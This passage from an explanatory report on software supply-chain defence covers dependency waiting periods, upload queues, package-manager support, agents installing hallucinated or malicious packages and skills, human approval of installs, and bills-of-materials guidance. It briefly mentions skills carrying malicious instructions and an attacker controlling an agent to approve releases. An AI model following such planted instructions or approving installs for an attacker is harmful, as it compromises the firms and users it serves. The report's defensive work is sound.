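A waiting period, or cooldown, works because other people usually find a malicious release quickly. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining one is unknown.

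These figures probably overstate how well waiting periods work, because the sample can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. They also don't show how well waiting periods work for components that few people watch. The fake Paperclip skills contained malicious instructions for three weeks before anyone reported them, so the firm would still have installed malware after a seven-day wait.

Waiting also doesn't help when an attack involves no new release. Schneider reports that on 24 June 2026 an attacker pointed 23 existing version tags of a GitHub add-on, `codfish/semantic-release-action`, at malicious code. Only users who had pinned a commit were safe. AIR's skill would also have passed any waiting period, because it turned harmful without a new release when the company replaced a linked page. A component whose accepted version contains code that stays inactive for months would pass too.

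#### Late security fixes

The most practical objection to waiting is that it also delays a firm's security fixes. Waiting is worthwhile only if the expected damage from malicious releases that someone would catch during the wait exceeds the expected damage from flaws left unpatched in the meantime.

For many projects, a seven-day wait would make little difference. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of Java packages, found that projects with no sign of using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a fix. Projects that had set Dependabot to propose every new version took 10.4 days. Those projects may be more careful, so the tool may not explain the whole gap. But a firm that moved from the first group to the second and added the seven-day wait would still get its fixes months earlier.

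Waiting does more harm to a firm that already installs fixes within a day. Dependabot therefore lets security updates skip the wait. It recognises them by a published security advisory, so a fix released before its advisory still has to wait. Attackers could try to pass off malware as an urgent fix. In the comments on Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), one reader pointed out that anyone can report a vulnerability. Another replied that a public vulnerability report draws attention, which attackers want to avoid. The garden firm lets a fix skip the wait only if a person has read the advisory and confirmed that it affects the firm.

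#### What happens if everyone waits

Cal Paterson makes a moral objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026). He argues that people who wait use those who don't as unpaid testers and are safe only because someone else gets hacked first. If everyone waited, the malware would also sit unnoticed until the waiting period ended.

William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in a November 2025 blog post, replied that security companies do most of the detecting because they profit from finding malware first. He also thinks some people will always want the newest version. According to a forum discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, scanning companies found the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks without needing a victim's report. The October attack on LiteLLM fits this account, since a researcher at a security company reported it 27 minutes after the malicious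 package appeared. Woodruff's reply is convincing for popular packages but weaker for obscure ones and for skills, which these companies seem to watch less closely.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, where the registry holds every new release for a few days before anyone can install it by accident. Meanwhile, scanners could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers, which would alert them if an attacker had uploaded it. Debian already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they reach its testing version. A queue would also protect someone who runs `pip install` outside a project, where no project's waiting period applies. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but doubts that registries can easily end instant publishing. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

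#### What the tools support

Most large package managers added waiting periods between September 2025 and June 2026. The table draws on Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), Schneider and Santos-Grueiro.

| Tool | Default wait | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm (JavaScript) | One day | Unless the user sets the period explicitly, pnpm installs a newer release if no older one fits |
| npm (JavaScript) | None | The user can set one |
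| pip (Python) | None | The setting has no effect with some copies of the registry |
| uv (Python) | None | The user can set one |
| Cargo (Rust) | None | Available only in test versions |
| Dependabot | Three days | Security updates skip it |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | Users can't change it |
| VS Code extensions | Two hours | Manual updates and some trusted publishers skip it |

Go and PHP's Composer were still discussing the idea. Defaults matter because few projects set a waiting period themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) covered 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, only 135 had ever set a waiting period, usually seven days. Dependabot has since made three days the default for everyone.

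### Agents that choose components

Relying on a waiting period means assuming that somebody picked the right component, and increasingly an agent makes that choice. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and 350 on a developer's machine. The developer figure is about 16 every working day, far more than anyone will review properly.

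Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent or a trusting developer to install it. In 2024, researchers found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The open model in the group did no worse than the rest.

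All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be doing this yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov tested single answers without lookup, so an agent that searches the registry first may do better.

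An agent shouldn't treat a name's existence as proof, though. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names suggested by small local models were already on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages uploaded to hold the name.

The rate of nonexistent names is much higher for skills. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 requests to 12 models and agents, with every recommended skill checked against the registries and GitHub. On average, 36.9% of the names that agents gave didn't exist. On real questions from developers' forums, the figure for models and agents together was 43.1%. Counting each distinct name once probably raises these rates, because a popular real skill counts only once however often an agent recommends it. Most of the models also finished training before the skill format existed. They could search the web, but a search for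 a name like `text-editor-tool` returns many results that don't show whether such a skill exists.

Making the agents choose from retrieved skills cut the rate from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-protected system named the right skill only about one time in six, and often gave no answer. For now, a firm is safer if the package manager or the network lets its agents install only from a list the firm has approved. Instructing the agent to follow the list is not enough, because the agent itself gets the names wrong.

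### Approvals a person should keep

People can't usefully approve everything an agent installs. Yuan and colleagues note that users tend to accept what their own agent recommends, and that the approval window often shows only the skill's name. In the tests in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), the agents never offered the user a choice of skills.

It makes more sense to automate the routine cases and keep a person for the few decisions that depend on judgement. At the garden firm, an update that meets every condition goes in without anyone's approval. A person decides in these cases:

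- The firm has never used anything from this publisher.
- A component asks for access it did not have before.
- Someone wants an exception, such as an urgent fix that skips the wait.
- The evidence has become weaker since the last release.
- The firm wants to bring back a component that it revoked.

The person approving the request sees the publisher, the release's age, the permissions requested and every outside address in the files. They approve from an account the agent can't use, because otherwise an attacker who controls the agent can approve the request too, much as the October attacker approved LiteLLM's release with a second engineer's token.

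### What governments advise

Recent government guidance concentrates on bills of materials, which list what a system contains. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials. The working group treats these as an addition to ordinary software bills of materials, which still apply because AI systems are also software. The elements fall into seven groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, says it expects the text to change as AI develops.

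The G7 guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The summary suggests that following the guidance could help firms meet some of those duties.

In July the US agency CISA and partners from Europe, Asia and elsewhere published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software in general and replaces a US text from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* says that organisations that make, buy or run software can all use SBOMs to find vulnerabilities and manage risks. NCSC NZ advises buyers of AI components to turn the risks it lists into questions and requirements for the vendor.

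For the garden firm, bills of materials help mainly with revocation, because they show where a bad component is in use. They don't determine which of the four outcomes the firm should choose.

### Who pays when volunteers maintain the component

A firm can question its vendors because it is their customer, but many packages and skills come from volunteers who have no contract with their users. Every new demand for evidence gives those volunteers more work. In April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, a small JavaScript package, manually published a security fix for an older version. That release would have failed pnpm's evidence rule. Five days later, they released the same fix again through their automated pipeline. Nobody has done this for semver, so its users have to write exceptions themselves. Santos-Grueiro found 994 repositories that had each written one for version 6.3.1.

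A strong argument for waiting periods is that they require no work from volunteers. An upload queue would move the cost to the registries. Paterson suggests that they could charge companies for faster review of urgent releases, and notes that Microsoft owns npm and that the foundation behind PyPI has corporate sponsors.

A firm that wants more evidence than a volunteer offers should produce it or pay for it. The firm can rebuild the package, read the source and test the skill itself, which is much less work than writing the component from scratch. If it publishes a signed summary of what it found, other users who trust the firm don't have to repeat the work, and the volunteer doesn't have to do anything.
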